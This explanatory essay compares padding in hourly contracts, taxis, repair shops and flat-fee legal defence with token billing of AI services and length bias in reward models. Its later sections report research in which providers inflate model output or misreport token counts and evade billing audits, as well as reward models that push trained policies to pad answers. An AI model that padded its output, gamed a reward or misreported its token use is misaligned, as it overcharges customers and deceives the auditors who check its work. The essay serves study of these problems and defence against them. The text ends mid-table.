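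The instructions also go beyond the order by covering firm-fixed-price, level-of-effort contracts, which pay a set sum for a stated amount of effort. This stops agencies from avoiding the order by setting a fixed price for effort. The instructions also cover contracts already under way if at least 18 months remained on July 15, 2026. Agencies should justify those contracts by July 15, 2027.

Agencies are using the new rules in *FAR Overhaul* as temporary departures from the formal regulation. Officials intend to make them permanent after public comment. In *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules*, Wakeman (2026) reported in June that the wider rewrite of the regulation had reached the public comment stage.

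### Repair shops and taxis

The order assumes that contractors respond to these incentives, but padding in government contracts is hard to measure because nobody knows how long the job should have taken. Economists have avoided this problem by posing as customers with jobs whose proper cost they already know.

Economists call a service a credence good when the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *The effect of priming on fraud* distinguishes two ways in which sellers exploit this. In overtreatment, the seller does more work than necessary, as when a taxi driver takes a detour. In overcharging, the seller bills for something the customer never received. Only overtreatment is padding as defined here. The difference matters for supervision because an accurate timesheet exposes overcharging but not padding, since the padded hours were actually worked. It also matters for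 services that bill by the token.

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, tested computer repair shops. Some customers told the shop that an insurer would pay for the repair, and others did not. The average bill was about €70 without insurance and over 80% higher with it. Most of the difference came from padding the repair with needless parts and falsely billing for extra working time.

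The researchers then asked 15 repair shops why insured customers paid more, and gave them five possible reasons to choose from. Most chose the reason that insured customers worry less about costs because someone else pays.

This experiment shows that shops billing for parts and time pad more when they expect nobody to question the bill. It doesn't show how much padding hourly billing causes, because it compared two groups of customers rather than two ways of paying. A shop that quoted a fixed price could also have quoted more to an insured customer. The uninsured bills may also have contained some padding, in which case the total padding was larger than the difference between the groups.

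A taxi fare is a closer match to an hourly contract, because the driver earns more for a longer trip. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, sent passengers on taxi rides in Athens posing as locals, Greeks from elsewhere or foreigners. A Greek visitor may not know the best route but is likely to know how taxi fares work, while a foreigner may know neither. This let the researchers separate the effect of not knowing the route from the effect of not knowing how fares work.

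Passengers who seemed not to know the route got significantly longer detours. Those who seemed not to know the tariff were about 15 percentage points more likely to receive a manipulated bill. A passenger's apparent income seemed to make no difference. The same fare rules applied to everyone, so every driver could gain from a detour, but drivers took longer ones when the passenger was less likely to notice. This is good evidence that padding depends on what the buyer can check as well as on how the buyer pays.

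In a later experiment in Athens, described in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter had some passengers tell the taxi driver that their employer would reimburse the fare. According to Riley (2017), in *Credence goods and misbehaviour by unscrupulous sellers*, the researchers took 400 rides, and drivers who knew that someone else was paying were much more likely to charge more than the distance justified. Checking only the route would not have detected this overcharging.

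Like these passengers, an official who approves a contractor's hours is spending someone else's money and often doesn't know how long the work should take. But the size of the effect probably differs, because a taxi driver will rarely meet the same visitor again, while a government contractor faces audits and usually wants another contract.

### When lawyers moved from hourly pay to flat fees

In the United States, courts appoint private lawyers for many criminal defendants who cannot afford one. In 2017 North Carolina required six counties to pay these lawyers a flat fee per case instead of by the hour. Other counties kept hourly pay, which allows a direct comparison between the two. The state based the flat fees on the average hours lawyers had spent on each type of case, so expected pay stayed about the same.

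*Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense* (Lee, 2021) compared the change in the six counties with the change elsewhere in the state. Lawyers on flat fees reported 11% fewer hours per case and closed their cases 25% sooner. The table gives the other main results. Its starting rates are approximate, calculated by dividing each change in points by the percentage change.

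| Outcome | Starting rate | Change in percentage points | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case closed on the day lawyer and client first met | 12% | +4.3 | +36% |
| Conviction | 43% | +4.7 | +11% |
| Conviction on the most serious original charge | 30% | +4.6 | +15% |
| Charges dismissed or reduced | 70% | −3.7 | −5% |
| Incarceration | 13% | +4.6 | +37% |

Convictions rose because more defendants pleaded guilty. To see the incentive, suppose a type of case takes five hours on average and the old rate was $60 an hour, which gives a flat fee of $300. A lawyer whose client pleads guilty after one hour makes $300 for that hour. If the case takes 20 hours, the same fee works out to $15 an hour. Under hourly pay, the lawyer would have earned $60 an hour either way.

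The fall in reported hours is the weakest part of this evidence. Lawyers on hourly pay have a reason to exaggerate their hours, and lawyers on a flat fee have little reason to record them carefully, so some of the 11% fall may be a change in reporting. The faster closings are harder to explain by changes in reporting, since they are measured from court dates. To check whether the results could be chance differences between counties, Lee repeatedly picked six of the 80 counties in the sample at random and treated them as if they had changed their pay, and the main results held up.

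Defendants' results got worse, so at least some of the lost hours had been useful work rather than padding. Lee found no significant change in the mix of lawyers taking these cases, so reduced effort is the most likely explanation.

A similar reform in South Carolina had a different result. After the whole state switched to flat fees, reported hours fell by 48% but outcomes for defendants didn't change, according to a 2018 study by Schwall that Lee cites. Lawyers were 25% less likely to go to court, and those who did go spent about 30% fewer hours there. Other people in the courtroom can see those hours, so the drop was more than a change in record-keeping. Fewer hours with unchanged outcomes is what one would expect if much of the hourly work had been padding. But because the whole state switched at once, there were no counties still on hourly pay for comparison, and the study may have missed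 an effect on defendants. North Carolina provides the stronger test of what happened to them.

The two studies are compatible if hourly pay leads to both useful work and padding, in proportions that vary by place. A flat fee discourages both, because the lawyer earns nothing more for an extra hour, whether or not it helps the client.

### The case for paying by the hour

The risk of losing useful work is one argument for hourly contracts. Another is that a fixed price can cost the buyer more when neither side knows how big the job is. Mayer Brown's *New Executive Order Makes Fixed-Price Contracts the Government's Default* (2026) warns contractors that in such cases fixed prices often lead to higher bids, restrictive assumptions about what the price covers, and disputes over who pays unexpected costs. Mayer Brown is a law firm that advises contractors, but its argument fits what happened in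 the First World War, when firms added large allowances for risk to their fixed-price bids.

Suppose a job is equally likely to take 800 hours or 1,600, and each hour costs the contractor $100. At an hourly rate of $110, an honest contractor would charge $88,000 or $176,000, an average of $132,000. A cautious contractor bidding a fixed price might ask for $165,000 to avoid losing money on the longer job. That is $33,000 more than the honest hourly average, or the price of 300 hours. Hourly billing would be cheaper on average unless the contractor padded the job by more than 300 hours, a quarter of the expected work.

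The buyer may find a bolder contractor who accepts a fixed price of $132,000. If the job turns out to need 1,600 hours, doing it properly will lose that contractor $28,000. The contractor could avoid the loss by skipping 280 hours of necessary work, and the buyer may not notice, because a job that can't be estimated often can't be specified either. An hourly contractor on the same job has no reason to stop early until the bill reaches the ceiling.

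The choice between hourly pay and a fixed price depends on which mistake the buyer can detect and how much harm it would do. Hourly pay makes more sense when missing work would do serious harm and someone competent can review the hours, as in the defence of a person facing prison. For routine work with a clear specification, a fixed price avoids padding and the buyer can check the result. Many jobs contain both kinds of work. *FAR Overhaul* tells officials to consider a fixed price for part of a contract when they can't set one for the whole. An agency could therefore pay by the hour to diagnose an old computer system, then ask for a fixed price to repair it.

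## Billing AI services by the token

Businesses that build on language models usually pay a provider one price for each token the model reads and a higher price for each token it writes. As in a time-and-materials contract, the price of each unit normally includes some profit, so the provider earns more when a job takes more units. The customer often sees less of the work than a client paying by the hour, because many models reason at length before answering and providers hide most of that text. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, customers pay for these reasoning tokens even though they cannot see them. At $25 per million output tokens, a 300-token answer that follows 2,700 tokens of hidden reasoning costs 7.5 cents, of which 6.75 cents pays for the reasoning.

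A token bill can grow in three ways without benefiting the customer. The provider can report more tokens than the model produced. It can make the model write more than the task needs. Or training may have made the model wordy, even if nobody meant to raise the bill. An accurate token count would expose the first, which is overcharging, but not the other two, which are padding.

### Why a token price rewards misreporting

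The same text can have several token counts because a model's vocabulary contains single characters and word fragments as well as whole words. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The bill would double, though the customer receives the same word and the computing cost is the same. The customer cannot prove which split the model used.

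The researchers proved that if the price of an answer is the sum of the prices of its tokens, the only prices that remove this motive are those where each token costs exactly as much as the characters in it. If one split of a word cost more than another, a provider whose model produced the cheaper split would gain by reporting the more expensive one. Every split of the same text must therefore cost the same, including the split into single characters. If all characters have the same price, the customer pays per character.

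The table applies both kinds of price to a million identical answers, assuming that the full sentence takes nine tokens.

| Answer | Tokens reported | Characters | Bill at $20 per million tokens | Bill at $5 per million characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus, reported honestly | 2 | 8 | $40 | $40 |
| Damascus, split more finely | 4 | 8 | $80 | $40 |
| The oldest city in the world is Damascus | 9 | 40 | $180 | $200 |

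Charging by the character removes any gain from the false split, but the provider still earns five times as much from the full sentence as from the single word. Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that this does not stop a provider from making the model wordier. The proposal also works only for text the customer can see, because nobody outside the company can count the characters in hidden reasoning.

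A provider could switch to charging by the character by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. This would keep its average profit margin about the same, but the margin would vary from answer to answer. In tests on one small Llama model, 92% to 94% of answers remained profitable. The loss-making ones tended to be in languages other than English, where each token covers fewer characters.

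A price per character would also protect customers from changes in how a model splits text. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7 could split the same input into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before (Willison, 2026, *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*). The price per token stayed the same. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, found that costs rose by 12% to 27% for customers who moved from the previous version, except on short prompts. Anthropic announced the change and said it improved how the model processes text, so this was neither misreporting nor padding, but it shows that a token is not a fixed unit of work.

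### Auditing the count

Providers could instead keep the token price and let a trusted outsider check the count. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes an audit for this purpose. The auditor knows the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, and uses them to estimate how many tokens the model would normally use for a given text. The auditor then compares this estimate with the reported count, adds up the evidence over successive answers, and accuses the provider of misreporting if the total crosses a threshold. In tests, the audit caught dishonest reporting within about 70 answers, with a less than 5% chance of accusing an honest provider.

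In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then acted as a dishonest provider and tried to evade this audit and two others. The table gives the largest average overcharge they achieved against each audit without detection.

| What the audit checks | Undetected overcharge |
|---|---|
| Whether samples of the hidden reasoning fit the answer (CoIn) | 1,469% |
| Whether the count fits a prediction from the question and answer (PALACE) | 247% |
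| Whether counts fit the visible text over many answers (the statistical audit) | 50.85% |

An overcharge of 1,469% turns an honest $100 bill for reasoning into about $1,569. CoIn accepted recycled reasoning because it tests whether the text is relevant, and a repeated passage is as relevant as the original. PALACE learns to predict reasoning length partly from data the provider supplies, so the provider could distort the predictions. The 247% figure applies to answers that exploited such a distortion. The statistical audit multiplies the evidence from successive answers, so many slightly low counts can cancel a few very high ones even when the total bill is far too large.

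Some fixes helped. For example, when the CoIn auditor chose its scoring method only after the provider had submitted the reasoning, the share of fabricated passages that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%. But all three audits rely on evidence that the provider controls, and Hoque and colleagues conclude that a reliable audit needs evidence from another source. One option is secure hardware that counts the tokens and signs a receipt. This would verify the count for visible text. For hidden reasoning, the hardware would also have to prove that the model generated the text, since a provider could otherwise feed the hardware filler.

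*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents, whose bills may cover many calls to a model through a broker. A broker could charge twice for one call and leave out another, and each receipt would still look genuine. In the proposed system, the customer signs a spending limit and a list of permitted models, and each company signs a record when it passes on or accepts a call. An auditor then matches every accepted call to exactly one charge. With receipts signed by the provider, this added 54 to 66 milliseconds to each request. The system needs the cooperation of the companies it checks, and like a timesheet, it cannot show whether the work was necessary.

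### When the provider makes the model write more

A provider can also increase the number of tokens a model actually generates. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five methods of doing this, ranging from hidden instructions to further training, on four open models. Every method made the average answer more than ten times as long on every model, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.88 percentage points. Auditing the token count would not reveal this padding, because the count is correct.

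Their own audit uses only the text that the service returns. It sends each question twice, once as written and once with a request for step-by-step reasoning. On an honest service, the request might lengthen an answer from 100 tokens to 200. On a service that already stretches its answers to 1,200 tokens, it might add only another 100, because the model is already close to the longest answer it tends to give. The audit treats growth of 60% or less as suspicious, and no growth as more suspicious. It uses 20 questions, and the three most suspicious results determine whether it raises an alarm.

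The audit detected inflation 85.1% of the time on average as the share of inflated answers varied from none to all. False alarms averaged under 2%, but reached 7.3% for one model that had only been told to be helpful. The researchers then tried the audit on 15 commercial services. It flagged seven, though they say this does not prove that any of the seven inflates its answers.

A plausible innocent explanation is that newer models already set out their reasoning without being asked, so a request for steps adds little. All seven flagged services advertised GPT-5.4 or later models, and none of the four offering the older GPT-4o mini was flagged. The researchers had calibrated the audit on open models, so it may be detecting wordiness that comes from training. Running it on OpenAI's own service with the same models would help settle the question.

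Providers can also sell more reasoning openly. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a provider charges 25% more than its computing costs and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The table shows the result for each of the two levels of reasoning the provider can choose.

| | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
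|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Value of the answer to the user | $1.40 | $1.80 |
| Computing cost | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| User's gain after paying | $1.09 | $0.55 |
| Provider's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |

The provider quadruples its profit by choosing more reasoning, although the added accuracy costs 75 cents to produce and is worth only 40 cents. The user stays because the only rival's best offer is worth about 38 cents after payment. The extra tokens improve the answer, so they are not strictly padding, but the user would be better off without them. A rival offering a gain of 60 cents would force the provider back to less reasoning, so competition helps when rivals offer users similar value. In simulated markets based on open models, the researchers found inefficiency of up to 19%, compared with the best combined result for users and providers.

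### Evidence from real services

The large overcharges above come from experiments and show what a dishonest provider could do. There is little evidence of what providers actually do. The best comes from *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten gateways, companies that resell access to other firms' models. For GPT-4o, eight charged exactly what their published prices and reported token counts implied. The other two charged 7.6% more and 62.8% more ($11.09 instead of $6.81).

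Those two gaps are errors or overcharges in the price, and they provide little evidence about padding. The check also relies on each gateway's own token count, so it would not detect a false count. One of the eight gateways that passed reported about 365,000 output tokens for a set of questions that took about 201,000 on the official service. A false count, a wordier model or a hidden instruction could each explain the difference, and the billing figures cannot show which.

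In a smaller check of a model developer, Anthropic, the software company Playcode sent paid requests to several Claude models. The billed input tokens exactly matched the count from Anthropic's public counting tool. However, both numbers come from Anthropic, and the check did not cover reasoning tokens.

### What keeps token bills down

Comparing providers by their published prices per token can mislead customers. A dishonest provider could halve its advertised price, report twice as many tokens and earn the same from each answer while attracting more customers. Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that competition can strengthen the motive to misreport this way. They also expect reputation to restrain small providers less than large ones, because small providers have less to lose.

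Comparing the cost of a finished task works better because it reflects both the price per token and the number of tokens used. The investor Tunguz notes that Claude Opus 4.5 cost 67% more per token than Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model but used 76% fewer tokens to reach the same outcome. A task that cost $1 on Sonnet would cost about 40 cents on Opus. A developer competing for customers who compare costs this way has a reason to cut needless tokens.

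Readers also tire of long answers, which limits visible padding. When Chen and colleagues had another model judge how natural the inflated answers looked, only 25% passed under the most aggressive method, compared with 98.5% of ordinary answers. But 97% passed under two of the milder methods, and readers don't see hidden reasoning, so its length doesn't tire them. Customers can also set a spending limit. Like the ceiling in an hourly contract, it caps the loss but doesn't show whether there was any padding.

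The incentive reverses when customers pay a flat monthly subscription. The provider then pays to compute every needless token and earns nothing from it. A company that sells the same model both ways has a reason to train it to be concise, though it could still set the model to reason longer for customers who pay by the token. But a flat fee, like a fixed price, also gives the provider a reason to cut useful work.

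### Paying for a completed task

Charging per completed task would tie payment to a result and make the provider bear the cost of padding, but it is hard to agree on what counts as completed. Suppose a company pays $1 for each customer complaint that an AI agent resolves. Out of 100 customers, 60 confirm that the agent solved the problem, 15 ask for a human, and 25 leave without saying anything. The bill is $60 if only confirmed solutions count and $85 if silence counts too. Some of the silent customers were satisfied and others gave up, but the provider has an incentive to count them all and could earn more by making a human harder to reach.

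A provider paid per task, like the North Carolina lawyers on flat fees, gains from doing the least work that will pass. Artola Velasco and colleagues propose an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality, and the winner's payment depends on how much more value it offers than the runner-up. This removes the reward for needless computing, but someone still has to measure the quality. Quality is easiest to measure when both sides can agree on a test beforehand, such as a fixed set of checks that a program must pass. Even then, the provider may build a program that passes the checks but fails in ordinary use.

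## Reward models that prefer longer answers

Developers can reward a model for completing a task only if they can test whether the task is complete, and most questions put to a chatbot have no such test. No fixed rule can check whether an explanation of inflation or a letter of condolence is good. Developers therefore train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and use its scores to train the policy. If those scores rise with length, the developer unintentionally rewards the policy for effort.

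### From pairs of answers to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that produces a single number instead of the next token. Its training data are questions with two answers each, one of which a person or another AI preferred. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which comes from a 1952 statistical method for ranking things by paired comparison. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, write it as:

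loss = −(1/N) × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

N is the number of pairs, x is the question, y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and r is the score. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) turns the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that people prefer y_w. If y_w scores 2 points more than y_l, the predicted probability is 88% and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the pair adds 0.69. If y_w scores 2 points less, the probability is 12% and the pair adds 2.13.

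This loss does not specify what the score should measure, so any feature that helps predict people's choices will lower it, and length often helps. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used preference data from Anthropic in which people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. A reward model that could detect only which answer was longer would minimize its average loss on this data by giving the longer answer a bonus of ln(0.58 ÷ 0.42), or about 0.32 points. This would cut the loss from 0.693 to 0.680.

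Reward models tend to score longer answers somewhat higher because they judge content imperfectly and length is much easier to detect than accuracy. Many of the longer answers were probably preferred because they contained useful detail, but padded answers get higher scores too. The standard reward model that Zhao and colleagues trained picked the preferred answer 81% of the time when it was the longer one and only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one.

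### How training amplifies a small bonus

The next stage trains the policy to maximise the score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the policy that does best under these terms:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose that model is equally likely to write a concise answer or a padded version of it, and the padded version scores 0.32 points more because people chose the longer answer in 58% of cases. With β at 0.1, the best policy is about 25 times as likely to write the padded version, so it does so 96% of the time. Training can therefore turn a weak preference in the data into a much stronger one in the policy, although real training usually stops short of this optimum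 and the exact figure depends on the scale of the scores.

*What to Edit Next* (2026) documents a reward model's preference for longer answers, and the effect of training on it, in a system that suggests further edits to an image. The reward model was trained on data about users' clicks. The researchers wrote ten pairs of suggestions that asked for the same edit, with needless modifiers added to one of each pair, and the reward model scored the padded one higher in all ten. If it had no preference, that would happen about once in a thousand tries. Training on this preference alone lengthened the average suggestion from 11.9 to 17.0 characters, adding modifiers but no new content.

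The problem was well known by 2023, when Singhal and co-authors published *A Long Way to Go*, a study of length in this kind of training. They reported that rewarding length alone could also raise measured quality. In contrast, *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) found that length was the only simple reward it tested that correlated negatively with the scores of a trusted reward model. Benchmarks judged by language models had a similar weakness, because the judges also favoured long answers. AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers, gained a length-controlled version in 2024 that adjusts the win rate for differences in length.

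### Recent measurements

Length bias persists in newer reward models, though not always in the same direction. Li and colleagues trained a standard reward model and found a correlation of 0.533 between its scores and answer length on the RM-Bench benchmark. In a linear fit, length would account for about 28% of the variation in scores. Some of this correlation could be legitimate, since longer answers may be better on average. But the preferred answers in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, counting the question). Li and colleagues conclude that the Bradley-Terry loss itself tends to make models learn simple patterns such as "longer is better". Another possible explanation is that a few very long rejected answers raised the average, while the preferred answer was still longer in most pairs.

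A controlled test of length bias needs answers that differ in length but not in correctness. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran such a test using school mathematics problems. For each problem, they had a language model write a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). They measured how often each of five reward models scored each correct version above the wrong answer. A reward model without length bias would do so equally often for both versions.

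The oldest of the five reward models, based on DeBERTa, picked the correct answer no more often than chance when it was short, but usually picked it when it was wordy. Several of the four newer models, which rank near the top of reward-model benchmarks, had the opposite bias and more often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

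Newer reward models may still cause padding. One of the four, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, also supplied the scores in a chat experiment in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. The table shows benchmark scores before training, after ordinary training, and after training that scaled down the rewards for longer answers. Average answer lengths, in tokens, are in brackets.

| Policy and benchmark | Before training | Ordinary rewards | Rescaled rewards |
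|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

Ordinary training doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto and raised its score. Training with rescaled rewards produced a slightly higher score with answers of almost the original length. Comparing the two runs shows that the text added by ordinary training was padding.

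The same reward model can therefore penalise wordy answers to mathematics problems and still lead a chat model to write twice as much. Fein and colleagues' own figures support this, since the reward model's scores correlated positively with length (0.267) on a broad benchmark. A test of length bias on one kind of question is weak evidence of how a reward model will behave on another.

### Fitting the length curve and removing it

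The simplest correction is a flat penalty per token. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model with a penalty of 0.001 per token, and it averaged 61.4% accuracy on nine benchmarks, compared with 62.8% for their baseline.

One weakness of a fixed per-token penalty is that length bias isn't linear. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure the bias before removing it. They first train a reward model in the usual way, leaving the bias in, and train a much smaller model to predict its scores from answer length alone. In their data, the predicted score rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell, so a fixed per-token penalty large enough for short answers would penalize long ones too much. Finally, they train the reward model on the preference pairs again, with an added penalty for any correlation between its scores and the smaller model's predictions.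 Training alternates between the two models every eight steps so that the smaller model's predictions reflect whatever bias remains.

Afterwards the reward model picked the preferred answer 74% of the time when it was longer and 66% when it was shorter, a gap of 8 percentage points instead of 24. Overall accuracy barely changed (69.8% against 70.1%). The researchers then had each reward model choose the best of eight answers by Qwen2.5-7B. The corrected model's choices averaged 125 tokens instead of 148, and their length-controlled win rate was 72.6% instead of 68.3%.

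*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects scores for length bias without retraining. It treats each score as true quality plus a bias, estimates the part due to length from answers that the reward model has already scored, and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues tested this method on five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval answers, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection and training compare answers to the same question. Within each question, the scores of all four newer reward models now fell with length, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On mathematics problems, the scores of all five rose with length.

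Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. They subtract the average activations for concise correct answers from the average for wordy correct ones, and treat the result as the direction that represents length. They then remove that component from each new answer's activations before the last layer computes the score. For the DeBERTa model, this cut the correlation between score and length on a broad benchmark from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across the five reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Within AlpacaEval questions, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. For that test, the researchers computed a new direction from chat answers, because one taken from mathematics may not suit open-ended questions.

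Li and colleagues' own method also works on the activations. It penalises the reward model during training if a second network can predict from its activations which of two answers is longer. The correlation with length on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. Even so, a Llama policy trained with the corrected reward model averaged 679 tokens per answer, against 754 for one trained with the baseline, and won 54.3% of comparisons between the two. The remaining correlation may partly reflect longer answers that really were better.

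### Training pairs that separate length from content

These methods correct a bias that the training data have already introduced. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) change the data instead. They generate two kinds of artificial answer pair, because natural answers rarely differ in length without also differing in content. In one kind, the answers have the same meaning but different lengths. In the other, they are about the same length but differ in content, for example because one leaves out a detail or gets a fact wrong.

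Pairs of equal length help because the Bradley-Terry loss depends on the difference between the two scores. A bonus for length adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out, so the reward model can lower its loss only by judging content. The pairs with the same meaning help mainly to find the bias, by showing where a change in length alone reverses the reward model's choice. Kim and colleagues then retrain the reward model on selected pairs and report less length bias in its scores and more concise answers from the policy.

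*DynaCF* (2026) measures such reversals. Suppose the preferred answer scores 3.0 and the rejected one 2.0, a margin of +1.0. If the preferred answer scores only 1.5 when rewritten without the surplus words, the margin becomes −0.5, and the method records a change of 1.5 and a reversed preference. Both approaches depend on rewrites that keep the content the same. If a shorter version also loses a useful example, the reward model learns to ignore the example along with the padding.

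### Rescaling rewards within a group

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and adjust the scores during policy training. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer relative to others for the same question:

rescaled reward = reward ÷ (1 + α × length ÷ average length in the group)

In a group that averages 600 tokens, with α at 0.33, the value the researchers chose, a 400-token answer keeps 82% of its reward and an 800-token answer keeps 69%. If both start with a reward of 0.9, the shorter one ends with 0.74 and the longer one with 0.63, so padding lowers the reward. If the shorter one starts with only 0.6, it ends with 0.49, and the longer one scores higher. In this group, doubling the length from 400 to 800 tokens increases the final reward only if it raises the original reward by more than 18%.

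Unlike a subtracted penalty, this method gives the policy nothing to gain from a short, worthless answer, because a reward of zero stays at zero. Rewards must never be negative, since shrinking a negative reward would raise the score of a long, bad answer. The chat experiment meets this condition because the researchers, to make training more stable, convert the difference between each score and that of a reference answer to a number between 0 and 1.

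To protect good answers, they choose α so that an answer of average length with the highest reward in its group should not end up with a below-average rescaled reward. In a short trial at the start of training, they look for the largest α that meets this condition at least 99.9% of the time. With α at 1.0, answers became much shorter but improved little on the starting model. At the chosen setting, Qwen3-8B's answers first grew longer during training and then shrank as its scores levelled off, which suggests that the model learned to add useful material before it learned to cut unnecessary text.

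### Monitoring length during training

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes the training of a model that reasons at length before answering. For tasks without a single right answer, such as creative writing, a reward model compared each output with a reference answer and scored it −1, 0 or 1. The reward model tended to choose longer outputs over better, more concise ones. Before policy training, the developers tried to correct this with training data of more varied lengths, examples designed to expose the bias, and changes to the reward model's architecture. Length bias still often appeared once policy training began.

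The developers therefore monitored the policy as it trained. If outputs grew longer and reward rose without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning, they immediately recalibrated the reward model. They also clipped and normalised the rewards to limit the effect of extreme scores.

*MiniMax-M1* gives no figures for how much padding monitoring prevented, so the evidence for monitoring is much weaker than for rescaling. The reasoning is sound, though, because a test before training covers only existing answers, and the policy may later produce a kind of padding that the test didn't include. Like a buyer's supervision of an hourly contract, monitoring works only if someone can tell useful additions from needless ones, which requires developers to have a separate measure of task success.

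### Questions that deserve long answers

Many users want detail, and a reward model that ignores length altogether may penalise detailed answers. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) write that people tend to prefer longer answers when they ask for something to be explained as if to a five-year-old, but want a direct answer when they ask what gives garlic its spice. The researchers argue that earlier corrections suppressed length equally on both kinds of question and made reward models less accurate.

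Their experiment compared a standard reward model with three corrected ones. One came from training data balanced by length. Another, ODIN, learns separate scores for length and quality and discards the length score. The third, their own, keeps both scores and adds a component that reads the question and decides how much length should count:

score = quality score + weight for this question × length score

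The table shows how often each reward model chose the wrong answer and how policies trained with the corrected models fared against one trained with the standard model. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and the remaining cases were ties.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors where length matters | Errors where it doesn't | Policy's average length | Wins and losses against standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
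| Standard | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25% and 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28% and 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37% and 28% |

The error rates are less informative than they look because Bu and colleagues sorted the questions by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. "Length matters" therefore largely means that the longer answer won. A reward model that always chose the longer answer would do very well on those pairs even if it ignored the content. Zhao and colleagues make this point about their own results, where accuracy on such pairs also fell after the correction. They attribute the fall to the loss of a shortcut, while Bu and colleagues regard the fall in their results as damage.

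Overall accuracy and the quality of the trained policies are better evidence, and on both measures the results depend on the method. In Bu and colleagues' test, the two blunt corrections lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, and the policies trained with them lost more comparisons than they won. The judge may account for some of those losses, since language models tend to favour longer answers. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that length influences such judges through the amount of information an answer contains. But the adaptive model's policy also wrote shorter answers than the standard one and still won more often than it lost. Zhao and colleagues' correction, which doesn't adapt to the question, improved the answers with almost no loss of accuracy.

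Bu and colleagues are therefore right that a correction can go too far, and the newer reward models in Fein and colleagues' test are further examples. It is less clear that every correction must adapt to the question. A correction should clearly adapt when users ask for a particular length, and *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* trains a reward model to treat such requests separately from preferences about content.

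### When one bias replaces another

A correction can also remove length bias but strengthen another bias. Length is only one of several features that raise a reward model's score without improving the answer. If a penalty stops padding from raising the score, the policy can still raise it through the other features. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

They tested it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with the same Skywork reward model as in the Qwen experiments. The reward was the reward model's score minus λ for every 100 tokens, with λ at 0, 4 or 8. They did four training runs of 600 steps at each setting. The table compares the runs with no penalty (λ = 0) to those with the strongest penalty (λ = 8).

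| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
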